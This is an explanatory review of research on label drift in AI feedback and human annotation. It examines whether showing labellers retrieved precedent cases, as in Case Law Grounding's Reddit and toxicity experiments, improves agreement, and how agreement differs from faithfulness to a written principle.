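# Do retrieved precedent cases reduce label drift in AI feedback? Experiments and how to measure the effect

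## What label drift is and why past cases might reduce it

In AI feedback, a language model does work that human raters used to do in training or checking an AI system. The model compares an output with a written principle and records a decision, such as keep or remove. But a written principle rarely settles every case. Two models can interpret the same sentence differently, and one model can interpret it differently after an upgrade. Label drift occurs when labellers come to treat similar items differently while the text they apply stays the same.

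One proposed remedy, borrowed from the courts, is to retrieve similar past decisions, or precedents, and show them to the labeller before each new decision. If labellers then agree more often, they may have come to read the text in the same way, or they may be repeating the past decisions, including any mistakes.

### How AI feedback works

The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in 2022. People first write a list of principles, the "constitution". *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases after that. In the first, a model designed to be as helpful as possible answers prompts meant to draw out harmful responses. A copy of the model criticises each answer using one principle picked at random, and the model rewrites the answer. After several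 rounds, the developers train a new model on the rewrites.

In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of responses. A labeller, usually another language model, receives each pair with a randomly picked principle and chooses the response that fits the principle better, and this choice is the label. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to produce responses that score higher, which are the kind the labeller preferred.

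In this second phase the model learns only from the labels, not directly from the principle, so the labeller's reading of the text becomes the rule in practice. He and colleagues give the example of "minimize harm", which a labeller could read as covering only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well. The labeller could switch between these readings without anyone noticing. Outside training, a model or a person must also interpret the text when moderating posts or grading answers under a written policy.

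### Three things that go by the name of drift

The simplest kind of drift is random variation, where the same labeller answers the same question differently when asked again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, put 29 comparisons to two small OpenAI models 50 times each. The flip rate, meaning the share of answers that departed from the model's own most common answer, averaged 13.6%. Flips were concentrated in a minority of questions. The median question had a flip rate of 4% for one model and 6% for the other, while eight of the 29 exceeded 20% for each. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so this was a stress test, and also shuffled the order of the responses, so some of the flipping may reflect a preference for whichever came first. Items that a labeller decides both ways are close calls, and people have them too. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*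 (2026), two annotators unknowingly relabelled 80 of their earlier items and kept 61 and 67 of their labels.

Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer is a simple fix for random variation that needs no precedents. Yagubyan found that 11 repeats were enough, on average, to recover the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability.

Repeating the labelling does not reduce stable differences between labellers. Yagubyan's two models agreed on 76% of questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Gwet's AC1 has the same form, but for a yes/no label it sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes labels.

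The choice between kappa and AC1 matters when one label dominates, as it usually does in moderation. Suppose two moderators each remove five comments out of 100 and never pick the same one. They agree on 90 comments, yet kappa is −0.05 while AC1 is 0.89. Kappa is low because they never agree on a removal, and AC1 is high because they agree on most comments. *TRACE* (2026) treats raw agreement as the main evidence and kappa as a conservative lower bound because 98.1% of its raters' verdicts fell into one category.

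Labels can also drift over time or between model versions. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave successive versions of commercial models the same conference submissions, review form and prompt. The share of papers on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, released seven months apart, on 183 randomly drawn submissions. It fell by 53 points between two versions of Google's Gemini on 60 submissions. This was far more than noise, since in a smaller sample the change of Opus version moved 15 of 22 papers below the acceptance line and none above it, while running either version a second time moved one paper. The older version was not obviously right, either. On that sample, Opus 4.6 put 82% of papers on the accept side and Opus 5.5 put 12%, compared with 31% of the human reviews.

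Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three pairs of neighbouring open-weight versions on a fixed pool of research proposals. Newer versions were not consistently stricter, so a user cannot rely on the same threshold adjustment after every update. One Qwen update became more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. A Mistral update gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

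Supplying more context did not help much either. When Zhang and Yang gave both versions the same facts about each proposal, the gap between versions barely narrowed, and irrelevant facts had much the same effect. When Guo's prompt stated that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the gap between the two Opus versions was 79 points. These experiments show that model versions given the same prompt can still apply different standards, but they are not evidence against precedents because neither used decided cases.

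Human labellers also change how they label over time, and this is harder to call a fault. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled manipulation techniques in dialogues, each labelling the same 30 texts at the start and again at the end. On average they kept about 65% of their labels for a given technique. Agreement between a person's earlier and later labels was 0.442 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, against 0.319 to 0.327 between different people. They had a calibration session in between, so not all of the change came from practice. Some of the change looks like learning, because a language model given 30 of the later labelled texts as examples predicted the main dataset's labels slightly better than one given the earlier versions (0.536 against 0.521 on a measure of overlap).

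*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a related process, "criteria drift," in which people grading model outputs added new criteria and reinterpreted old ones as they went, because they needed to see outputs before they knew what they wanted. A store of past cases would hold such people to their early labels, which would help if their early interpretation was sound but would be harmful if they had since learned better.

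### How much of the disagreement comes from the wording

He and colleagues wanted to measure interpretive ambiguity, their term for the room a principle leaves for different reasonable readings. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution as plain rules and asked five open-weight models whether chatbot responses from real conversations complied with them. The models ran without random sampling, so their disagreement reflects differences between the models far more than noise.

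They measure disagreement with Shannon entropy. For a given response, if *p*(*y*) is the share of judges who gave answer *y*, the disagreement is −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*). It is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented on more than half of the responses. The panel failed to reach consensus most often, 94% of the time, on a rule that responses must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality".

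The first remedy they tried was to tell every judge how to read a rule, without changing the rule. They wrote 12 reading strategies, adapted from the canons American courts use to interpret statutes, and applied each one to the five rules with the most disagreement.

| Rule (shortened) | Average entropy, no strategy | Best of 12 strategies | Worst of 12 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
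| Desire solely humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Instructions reduced disagreement, but much remained, and no strategy worked best for every rule. Telling judges to treat the items a rule lists as the complete list worked best for the equality and human-control rules but worst for the rule about assumptions.

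The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. A single model, Qwen2.5-32B, did all the judging, using each of the 12 strategies in turn, and the five rules were those on which its readings diverged most. With the best revisions, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, which come from five separate models.

The revisions show where such gains can come from. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and its revision says that they must not "promote or condone" them. A soup recipe plainly satisfies the revised rule, but it is unclear whether it satisfies the original. The revision removes this doubt by requiring less. He et al. had seven people check whether revisions kept the original meaning, and most of those from their reinforcement-learning method passed. A simpler method, which prompted a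 model for rewrites and kept whichever produced the least disagreement, did badly. For example, it turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a demand for a "safety-promoting song or rhyme".

He and colleagues report in their appendix that the equality rule, which split the five models more than any other, was the most stable of all 56 rules when Qwen2.5-32B read it under different strategies. So at least one model held firmly to a reading that others did not share. When labellers have different default readings of a text, clearer instructions may not be enough, and it makes sense to show them how past cases applied it. He and colleagues list *stare decisis*, the doctrine that courts should follow earlier rulings, among the law's ways of keeping interpretation consistent, but their experiments test only the other two remedies.

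### The legal argument for cases

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues at length for using precedents. It starts from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's view that general rules in ordinary language have a core of clear meaning and a fringe where the words don't settle whether the rule applies. No drafter can foresee every situation, so someone has to decide the cases at the fringe. In a system of precedent, each decision settles a little more of what the rule means.

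Caputo applies this to AI by comparing two models. One receives the words "justice" and "fairness" and applies the meanings it learned from its training data. The other also receives a set of decided cases that illustrate just and fair outcomes, looks for the pattern and extends it to the new case. The second model still relies on its own understanding of the words, but its developers can better predict what it will do because they chose the examples.

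Caputo takes a second argument from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People who disagree about principles can often agree on the outcome of a particular case, each for their own reasons. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. A group that cannot agree on a definition of fairness might still assemble a hundred decisions that all its members accept.

A team at the University of Washington has designed a repository along these lines. The team started with legal questions from Reddit and other sources and asked experts which facts, such as whether a user is a minor, would change what they consider a good AI response. A language model then generated variants of each case that differed in those facts, and members of the public judged the variants. Nobody had yet trained a model on the result when Caputo wrote most of the essay in 2024. Caputo has since begun working with the team.

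The main weakness, which Caputo acknowledges, is that a set of examples doesn't show the reader which similarities matter, because any two cases are alike and different in countless ways. Experts can address this by naming the important facts, but that brings their own views back in. Caputo prefers to combine principles, which guide the comparison, with cases, which give the principles content.

Strict legal precedent is binding, so a judge must sometimes follow a ruling they think is wrong. Courts accept this for the sake of stability, and appeals and legislatures can correct the worst results. If an AI feedback system also treats precedents as binding, an early mistake will keep affecting later labels unless someone builds a way to correct it.

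### How a system finds the relevant cases

A case store holds the past items and their labels. When a new item arrives, the system scores every stored case for similarity to it and retrieves the top few. Keyword search scores a case by the words it shares with the new item, giving more weight to rare words. It is quick and easy to inspect, but it misses paraphrases.

Embedding search avoids this problem. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then compares the lists, often by the cosine of the angle between them: cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖), which is 1 when *a* and *b* point in the same direction. The *k* cases closest to the new item are its *k* nearest neighbours, and *k* is often between one and ten.

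The system can then use the retrieved cases in different ways. It can paste them into the labeller's prompt as guidance, which Case Law Grounding did in an early test on Reddit and toxicity decisions. It can instruct the labeller to follow any case that applies. Or it can skip the labeller and choose the label by a vote over the retrieved cases' labels.

Caputo's worry about likeness is a practical problem here, because embeddings mostly capture topic and phrasing, while the right label under a policy may depend on something else. For example, "These people should all be thrown out" could refer to the fans of a rival football club or to an ethnic minority. The two comments would be close together in most embedding spaces, but a hate-speech policy would require opposite labels. A labeller who copies the label of the nearest precedent will miss this difference, even though it is clear from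 reading the policy.

### Agreement and faithfulness

Agreement is how often different labellers, or the same labeller at different times, give an item the same label. Faithfulness is how well a label matches what careful readers conclude from the principle text alone. Most studies of drift measure agreement, because that doesn't require a set of correct labels.

Even without precedents, a model can score consistently but match human ratings poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores on repeated runs 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but its scores tracked human ratings less well. On mathematics, its correlation with human ratings was close to zero (0.026).

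Precedents can widen the gap between agreement and accuracy. Suppose two raters label yes/no items independently, and each is right 80% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. If both instead copy the label of the same retrieved precedent, and that label is right for the new item 75% of the time, they agree on every item, but each rater's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

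The errors also become harder to find. With independent raters, at least one is wrong on 36% of items and the two disagree on 32%, so a supervisor who reviews every disagreement will see most of the mistakes. When both raters copy, they make the same mistake on 25% of items, and the supervisor would find none of these by reviewing disagreements. A model trained on those labels would learn the shared mistakes as if they were the policy.

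Real labellers will seldom copy every precedent, and partial copying makes a rise in agreement hard to interpret. Suppose that agreement between two raters rises from 68% to 82% once they see precedents. The precedents may have taught them to read the text better, so that each is now right 90% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 82%). Or the raters may copy the same precedent on about 44% of items and label the rest as before, which also produces 82% agreement but lowers accuracy to 78%. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need reference labels from people who never saw the precedents, or an experiment that deliberately switches the precedents' labels.

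## Reddit and toxicity decisions made from past cases

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) was one of the first direct tests of precedents as an alternative to written rules. Some labellers worked from a group's guidelines and others from similar past decisions. Chen and Zhang published the first version in October 2023 and the final version, with new participants and a new selection of items, in August 2025.

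In the final version, decisions built from past cases matched the groups' own decisions more often than decisions made from rules did, by 16 to 23 percentage points in four of five groups. The people who read the cases also gave their own verdicts, but in those four groups these were not detectably better than the verdicts of people who had read only the rules. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from reusing the recorded labels, and there is much less evidence that people learned the groups' standards from the cases.

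### From retrieved cases to a decision

An embedding search first retrieves the stored cases closest to the new item (15 in the final experiment). The labeller then marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable. A case counts as a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision. A fixed formula then combines the precedents' labels into the new label. In the 2023 version, the formula was a simple majority.

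One of the comments in the experiment invited readers to a Discord chat group for a Roblox game. Suppose a labeller looks through the 15 nearest comments and marks four as precedents, three of which moderators had removed. The precedents are binding, so the invitation is labelled "remove" even if the labeller would have kept it.

Chen and Zhang expected this to reduce disagreement because people find it easier to say whether two cases are alike than to say what an abstract rule means. The marks also leave a record, so a user who objects to a removal can argue that the precedent doesn't apply or that the moderators decided the earlier case wrongly.

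Labellers still have more freedom than the word "binding" suggests, because the formula holds them only to the cases they pick, not to the whole case store. They can see the past decisions while they choose, and 15 cases will often include both outcomes. Someone who has already decided to remove a comment can therefore mark only the cases that ended in removal.

The version for language models follows the same steps. The model receives a prompt with the new item, one retrieved case and that case's decision, and judges whether the case applies. The system repeats this for each of the 15 cases, with no memory between prompts. The formula, not the model, then produces the label.

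### The comparison with written rules

The final experiment had two tasks. In the first, 35 Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from communities they belonged to: r/Coronavirus, r/Games and r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault. In the second, 60 workers from the crowd-work site Prolific rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The design was split evenly between people who had seen toxic posts but never been targeted and people who had been targeted.

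For each group, the researchers put a random tenth of the items into the case store and drew the test items from the rest. Some participants saw the 15 nearest cases but no rules. The others saw rules instead of cases and made the final decision themselves. The rules were the community's published guidelines or, for toxicity, the original raters' instructions. Each participant judged ten items.

| Group | Accuracy with rules only | Accuracy with binding precedents | Gain (points) |
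|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, never a target | 56.0% | 72.1% | 16.1 |
| Toxicity, has been a target | 29.3% | 49.0% | 19.7 |
| r/Coronavirus | 66.7% | 90.0% | 23.3 |
| r/Games | 73.3% | 89.3% | 16.0 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 68.9% | 72.2% | 3.3 |

Accuracy here means a match with the group's own past decision. The gain was statistically significant in every group except AmItheAsshole.

The Reddit samples were small, with three batches of ten comments from AmItheAsshole, two from Games and one from Coronavirus. The 35 people were spread over six batches and two conditions, which averages about three people per batch in each condition. If three people judged the Coronavirus comments in each condition, the largest gain in the table is from 20 to 27 correct decisions out of 30, all on the same ten comments.

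Precedents improved the accuracy of the language model, OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-preview, more than they improved people's. The model's accuracy rose by 20.8 to 32.9 points in every group except, again, AmItheAsshole, where there was no clear gain. Chen and Zhang then tested the model on a larger set of items and added a third toxicity group. Its accuracy rose in all six groups, by between 9.2 points (Coronavirus) and 30.0 points (Games). The gain in AmItheAsshole was 13.3 points (*p* = 0.0047), so the small sample in the first test may explain the lack of a clear gain there.

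In these comparisons, participants given rules made the final decision themselves, while a formula made it for participants given cases. The gain could therefore come from reading cases instead of rules, or from using a formula to make the final decision.

### When people saw the cases but decided freely

The experiment can separate these explanations. After marking the precedents, each participant also said what they thought the decision should be, and could ignore the cases they had just marked. Chen and Zhang compared these free decisions with those of participants who saw only rules.

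In four of the five groups, there was no significant difference between people's own verdicts and the rules (*p* = 0.635 and 0.360 for the two toxicity groups, 0.458 for Coronavirus and 0.266 for Games). Binding precedents, which applied a formula to the same people's marks on the same cases, clearly beat the rules in all four of these groups.

If the participants had learned their group's standard from the cases, their own verdicts should have improved too. The useful information seems to have been in the past labels, which the formula reused and the participants partly disregarded. The result is also evidence against the idea that people simply marked cases that supported a verdict they had already reached. If they had all done this, the formula would have returned their own verdicts, with the same accuracy.

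This doesn't prove that reading cases has no effect. With so few items, a real improvement of several points could easily go unnoticed, and in Games the free decisions came close to the binding ones at some retrieval sizes. The free verdict also always followed the marking exercise, which may have changed it, so the experiment didn't test the effect of reading cases alone.

AmItheAsshole showed the opposite pattern. Free decisions there were 20.0 points more accurate than decisions from rules (*p* = 0.020), which puts them at about 89%, while binding precedents reached only 72%. Chen and Zhang suggest that the reason is the comments. Some describe a conflict in great detail, so the embedding search can match them on details irrelevant to the decision. Even a relevant precedent may carry the wrong label for the new comment because something else in it led to the removal. For example, moderators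 may have removed a comment about a family quarrel because it ended with an insult. A reader can see that a new comment about a similar quarrel contains no insult, but a formula that only counts labels can't use that difference.

This is the best sign in the study that people can learn something from precedents beyond their labels. But it is only one of five results, and it is based on about 30 comments. A standard correction for five comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, which this result would not meet.

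The study has no matching result for language models. The researchers could not fit all the precedents into a single prompt, so they tested decisions made without a formula only with people. They left it to later experiments to test how a model decides when it has the cases but no formula to follow.

### How much copying achieves by itself

Chen and Zhang also calculated how well a system would do if nobody judged whether the cases applied. Their nearest-neighbour line treats all the retrieved cases as precedents and applies the usual formula to their labels. This is pure copying, because the new item plays no part after retrieval.

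In the human experiment, people read 15 cases and judged whether each one applied, but decisions built from their selections did not differ significantly from the nearest-neighbour line. The researchers conclude that case selection made a limited contribution, and that a good set of precedents may matter more. Selection may have helped a little where retrieval went wrong. The nearest-neighbour line dipped at three cases in Coronavirus and at ten in Games, and decisions based on people's selections did better at those points.

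At every retrieval size, the accuracy of the language model's selections was statistically indistinguishable from that of people's. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to automate the marking, but matching people is a low bar if marking adds so little on these items. Other researchers have dropped the marking and tested a plain vote of past cases on moderation policies that change.

The study's other reference line, the oracle, gives an upper limit on accuracy. It counts an item as correct if at least one retrieved case has the right label, since a perfect selector could have picked that case alone. Oracle accuracy approached 100% as the number of retrieved cases grew.

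This result is weak evidence that the case store nearly always held a suitable precedent, because with only two possible labels the oracle can easily succeed by chance. Suppose that each retrieved case has the right label with probability *q*, independently of the others. The oracle then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, where *k* is the number of cases retrieved. If *q* is 0.5, as with coin flips, the oracle is right on 50% of items with one case, 87.5% with three and more than 99.9% with 15. A perfect score with 15 cases therefore mostly shows that both labels appeared among them. Even on the five-point toxicity scale, random labels would give the oracle a score of about 96% with 15 cases.

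The number of retrieved cases made little difference to the decisions. Chen and Zhang tested 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 cases and found no consistent relationship with accuracy and no significant change from one number to the next. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for the toxicity group that had never been a target, and at about five for Coronavirus. In Games it was still rising at ten. In AmItheAsshole it rose and then fell, and even its peak was not significantly higher than accuracy with the rules (*p* = 0.079).

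The researchers still advise against very small sets because results with one to three cases were erratic. With so few cases, one misleading neighbour can decide the outcome. They obtained the figures for smaller sets by discarding marks from the full set of 15, so these figures do not show how people would have marked cases if they had seen only three.

The toxicity task also allows an unplanned comparison between two groups who judged the same posts with the same retrieved cases. Only the ratings attached to those cases differed, because each group saw ratings from people like themselves. Binding precedents reached 72.1% accuracy in one group and 49.0% in the other. For people who had been targets, accuracy also tended to fall when the system used more than one case, as did the nearest-neighbour line. Chen and Zhang attribute this to targets paying more attention to context, which makes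 their rating of one post a poorer guide to their rating of a similar one. Alternatively, their average ratings may have been noisier. In either case, good retrieval is not enough if similar items don't have similar labels.

### Agreement on the label and agreement on the reasons

Binding precedents also raised agreement among the Reddit users. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.737 with precedents and 0.139 with rules in Games, 0.489 and 0.07 in Coronavirus, and 0.605 and 0.346 in AmItheAsshole. Precedents had no consistent effect in the toxicity groups. Chen and Zhang suspect that members of a community share norms that help them use its past decisions, and that people who only share an experience lack such norms.

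The 2023 version looked more closely at what people were agreeing about. Chen and Zhang recruited 156 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowd-work site, and had five people judge each item in each condition. In one task, workers again decided whether to keep or remove Reddit comments. In the other, which also used AmItheAsshole, they judged whether the poster had behaved badly. In the final version, people moderated comments in that community instead, so the two sets of AmItheAsshole results measure different things.

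The items were also deliberately hard. For each task, the 48 items were chosen so that copying either the nearest neighbour or the nearest ten gave the right answer no more than half the time. The table gives average accuracy and median kappa.

| Measure | Fault, rules | Fault, cases | Moderation, rules | Moderation, cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (binding, for cases) | 49.6% | 59.2% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
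| Accuracy of free decisions after seeing cases | – | 53.7% | – | 47.9% |
| Agreement on the label | −0.132 | 0.131 | −0.105 | 0.328 |
| Agreement on which rules or cases apply | −0.128 | −0.042 | −0.097 | −0.067 |

The gain in accuracy from binding precedents was significant for moderation (*p* ≈ 0.027) but not for judgments of fault (*p* ≈ 0.063). Free decisions were less accurate than binding ones on both tasks, and workers agreed with each other less when they decided freely. For moderation, free decisions were slightly less accurate than decisions made from rules. Most groups showed the same pattern in the final version.

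Workers with precedents agreed more often about the label, but their agreement about which cases applied stayed slightly below chance, as the bottom row shows.

A binding formula can produce this result without any shared understanding. Suppose 12 of the 15 retrieved comments were removed, and two people each pick five of the 15 at random without reading anything. Each person's majority will be "remove" unless they happen to pick all three of the kept comments, a chance of about 2%, so the two people will give the same label about 96% of the time.

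Chen and Zhang give more innocent reasons for the low agreement on cases. They let each worker decide how similar a case had to be, and the workers had many more choices to make about cases than about labels. Two careful people can also pick different precedents that are equally good. So the workers may not have been copying, but the figures still show that a rise in label agreement under this method is poor evidence that people have come to read a rule the same way.

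The 2023 results from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo are harder to explain as copying. The model scored 62.5% on judgments of fault with rules and 87.5% with cases. On moderation it scored 70.8% with rules and 93.8% with cases, or 45 of the 48 items. A model that followed the majority of the nearest cases would have been wrong on at least half of these items, so gpt-3.5-turbo must have been distinguishing between the cases in some useful way.

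The basis for the model's distinctions is unclear. It may have picked out the cases that resembled the new one in relevant respects. It may also have identified the new comment as the kind that Reddit moderators remove or keep, and then marked the cases whose labels matched, since the labels were visible. Chen and Zhang note that the posts predate the model's training cutoff, although they don't expect the model to have seen the decisions. Knowledge of Reddit should have helped the model with rules as well, so it cannot easily explain the whole gain. But visible labels would let the model use that knowledge when choosing cases.

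The comparison is also biased against copying, because the researchers picked items on which nearest neighbours did badly. Any method that makes different mistakes will look good beside it. In the final version, which used randomly drawn items, copying was already accurate and selecting cases no longer had an advantage. Precedent selection may well matter most on unusual items, but the two versions differ in too many other ways to establish that, including their participants and models.

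### What the reference labels leave out

These accuracy figures depend on which decisions count as correct. The Reddit comments came from NormVio, a dataset that Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*. They looked for comments that moderators had removed with an explanation citing a rule by number or quoting its exact words. For comparison, they included up to two conversations from the same post in which moderators had not intervened.

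A "remove" label records a moderator's decision under a particular rule, while a "keep" label means only that nobody removed the comment, possibly because no moderator saw it. A labeller who correctly spots a violation that moderators missed will therefore score lower on accuracy, and the case store will include similar oversights as precedents for keeping comments.

The participants with cases saw 15 samples of the behaviour that the researchers were scoring, and the participants with rules saw none. Past decisions show how strict the moderators are and which violations they let pass, so they would help anyone predict the next decision even if they didn't make the rules clearer.

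Predicting what moderators will do is a different skill from applying their written rules. Park and colleagues found that most of the written rules in their data went unenforced, and that communities varied widely in how they enforced others, such as rules on civility. Suppose a community bans low-effort jokes but its moderators remove only insults. A labeller scored on agreement with the moderators would do better by copying past decisions and keeping the jokes than by following the rules and removing them. In such a community, precedents would raise accuracy but make labels less faithful to the written rules.

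This is not necessarily a flaw for Chen and Zhang, who wanted decisions that reflect a group's norms and note that written guidelines are sometimes aspirational. But an AI feedback system is supposed to apply its principle text, so its developers need to know whether precedents move labels towards that text or away from it. The experiment did not measure this. NormVio records which rule the moderators cited for each removal, and the participants with guidelines ticked the rules they had applied. Comparing the two would have shown whether those participants removed comments for the same reasons as the moderators.

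The experiment also has little to do with drift over time. The researchers found no significant changes in archived copies of the community guidelines over the period, but they shuffled the comments before dividing them up, so a "past" case could be newer than the comment it helped to decide. They did not measure whether moderators had grown stricter, or whether precedents would have held later labellers to an earlier standard.

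Finally, no participant or model saw rules and cases together, although most people would expect precedents to work that way. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) has since tested this combination with two models, Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. Each model chose which rule, if any, a comment broke, on a Reddit benchmark and a set of examples organised around Facebook's hate-speech policy. The models received the full list of rules in one condition, and the rules plus similar past decisions, usually five, in another. The list of possible answers was the same in both.

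Jev generally chose the right rule more often when it had precedents as well as the written rules, so past decisions can add information that the rules lack. Laya was less consistent. Precedents often changed how frequently it reported a violation without making it better at telling violations from acceptable comments. A model can infer the proportion of removals from a handful of cases and adjust its own rate to match, which alone would raise its accuracy in some datasets. Chen and Zhang's participants could also have learned this proportion from their 15 cases, and the published accuracy figures do not separate that effect from a better understanding of the rules.

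## Human annotators who see earlier labels

Human annotators often see earlier labels while they work, and researchers studied the effects well before anyone proposed precedents for AI feedback. Some tools show annotators other items that already have labels, as a case store does. Others propose a label for the item itself, which the annotator can accept or change. In experiments, seeing rated examples of other items made people's ratings somewhat more alike when the scale was vague. Proposed labels had stronger effects, and in some tasks they made people more likely to repeat the tool's mistakes.

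### Measuring how far one person drifts

To tell whether seeing earlier labels makes an annotator more consistent, researchers need to know how much that person's labels change without them. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of the category they are labelling. For instance, someone collecting travel-related web pages might include restaurant reviews at first and later exclude them.

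To find out how common this is, the team had nine machine-learning experts label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that the experts gave an average of 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, which means each expert changed about 37 labels on average.

Some of these changes were probably slips, so the team also ran a chi-square test of symmetry. If a person's standard stays the same, changes from yes to no should be about as common as changes from no to yes. With two labels, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the counts of each kind of change. It exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time by chance. If 25 of the 37 changes went one way and 12 went the other, the statistic would be 4.6. Six of the nine experts changed significantly on this test, so most had shifted their standard. The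 test would miss shifts that cancel out, such as when someone starts accepting travel blogs and stops accepting the same number of airline pages.

Markiewicz and colleagues found further signs that a changed label can be a better one. When their annotators labeled the first 30 texts again, the psychologists and communication experts listed more possible consequences of the manipulation, rising from 2.28 to 3.27 per text. The number hardly changed for the adolescents, parents and teachers (from 2.45 to 2.51). The average annotation time fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes per text. The study had no correct answers to compare the labels with, but the experts seem to have noticed more the second time, and a measure of self-consistency would lower their scores for these additions.

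Researchers can also monitor annotators without giving them repeat items. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of tweets. All three tended to give longer runs of the same label as the work went on, and the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under nine seconds in the sixth batch.

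Longer runs of one label could mean annotators had begun to repeat their previous answer, but they also occur when that label becomes more common. If labels are independent and one of them has a share *p*, its average run length is 1/(1 − *p*), so a rise in *p* from 50% to 60% lengthens the average run from 2 to 2.5. Annotation speed was no better as a warning sign, because annotators spent about as long on tweets they all agreed about as on tweets they all labelled differently.

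### Letting people reorganise their own past labels

Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labelling, keeps a person's earlier decisions visible and easy to change. In Amershi's example, someone sorts items into "cat" and "not cat". Within each category they can make named groups, such as lions or cat posters. If they later decide that lions don't count as cats, they can move the whole group at once. They can also merge and split groups. An assisted version recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items to help with the decision.

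People labelled more consistently with structured labelling than with ordinary category buttons, and they preferred it. They also revised their labels significantly more often. Amershi reports significant differences in consistency, revisions and the number of groups, all at *p* < 0.038. These appear to be overall tests across the ordinary, structured and assisted tools, so they don't isolate the effect of showing similar items, the feature closest to retrieving precedents.

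The extra revisions matter because annotators can make old and new labels match either by following the old labels or by correcting them. Structured labelling allows both, whereas a fixed case store allows only the first. The gain in consistency is therefore better evidence for a case store that people can revise than for a fixed one. It also comes from people looking at their own past labels, so it is weak evidence about whether different people would agree.

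### Rated examples as marks on a scale

Before Case Law Grounding, Chen and Zhang worked with Daniel Weld on *Goldilocks* (2021), which applied a related idea to rating scales. Phrases such as "somewhat toxic" mean different things to different people, so *Goldilocks* placed items with existing ratings along the scale. Annotators could then judge whether a new comment was more or less toxic than the examples on either side.

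The project recruited 655 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for three studies. In the study of agreement, workers rated the toxicity of Wikipedia comments, how filling the food in a photograph looked, and the age of a person in a portrait. Some used a slider marked with written descriptions or numbers, while others used one marked with seven rated examples. Ten workers in each condition rated each item. The table shows the standard error of the ten ratings, averaged over items, on a scale from 0 to 1.

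| Task | Disagreement with written marks | Disagreement with rated examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.073 | 0.064 | −13% |
| How filling the food looks | 0.064 | 0.055 | −13% |
| Age | 0.028 | 0.044 | +61% |

All three improvements were statistically significant but modest. With ten raters, a standard error of 0.073 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.23, or nearly a quarter of the slider's range. Showing raters examples reduced the standard deviation to about 0.20.

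In the age task, the examples replaced written marks that gave ages in years, which everyone understands in the same way. Workers with examples saw seven faces and no numbers, so they also had to guess how old those people were. Chen and colleagues conclude that examples help mostly where people lack a shared understanding of the scale, and that examples should supplement the written marks. Their final design shows both. For AI feedback, this suggests that precedents will help more with a vague principle than with a precise one, and that removing the principle's text may make the labels worse.

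These results concern agreement, not accuracy, and a badly placed example could reduce disagreement while pulling everyone's ratings the wrong way.

Another study, by Chen and colleagues, tested whether seeing their own past ratings would make people more consistent. Each worker rated 20 items, and the tenth and twentieth were repeats of the first. All workers had three fixed examples for comparison, and in half the conditions the slider also showed their earlier ratings. The researchers left out the worker's earlier rating of the repeated item so that nobody could copy it.

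The outcome was the size of the change between the second and third ratings divided by the size of the change between the first and second. A ratio below 1 means the person's ratings are becoming more stable. Showing people their own past ratings had no significant effect on this ratio in any of the three tasks. In the toxicity task, people became more consistent with practice whether or not they saw their past ratings.

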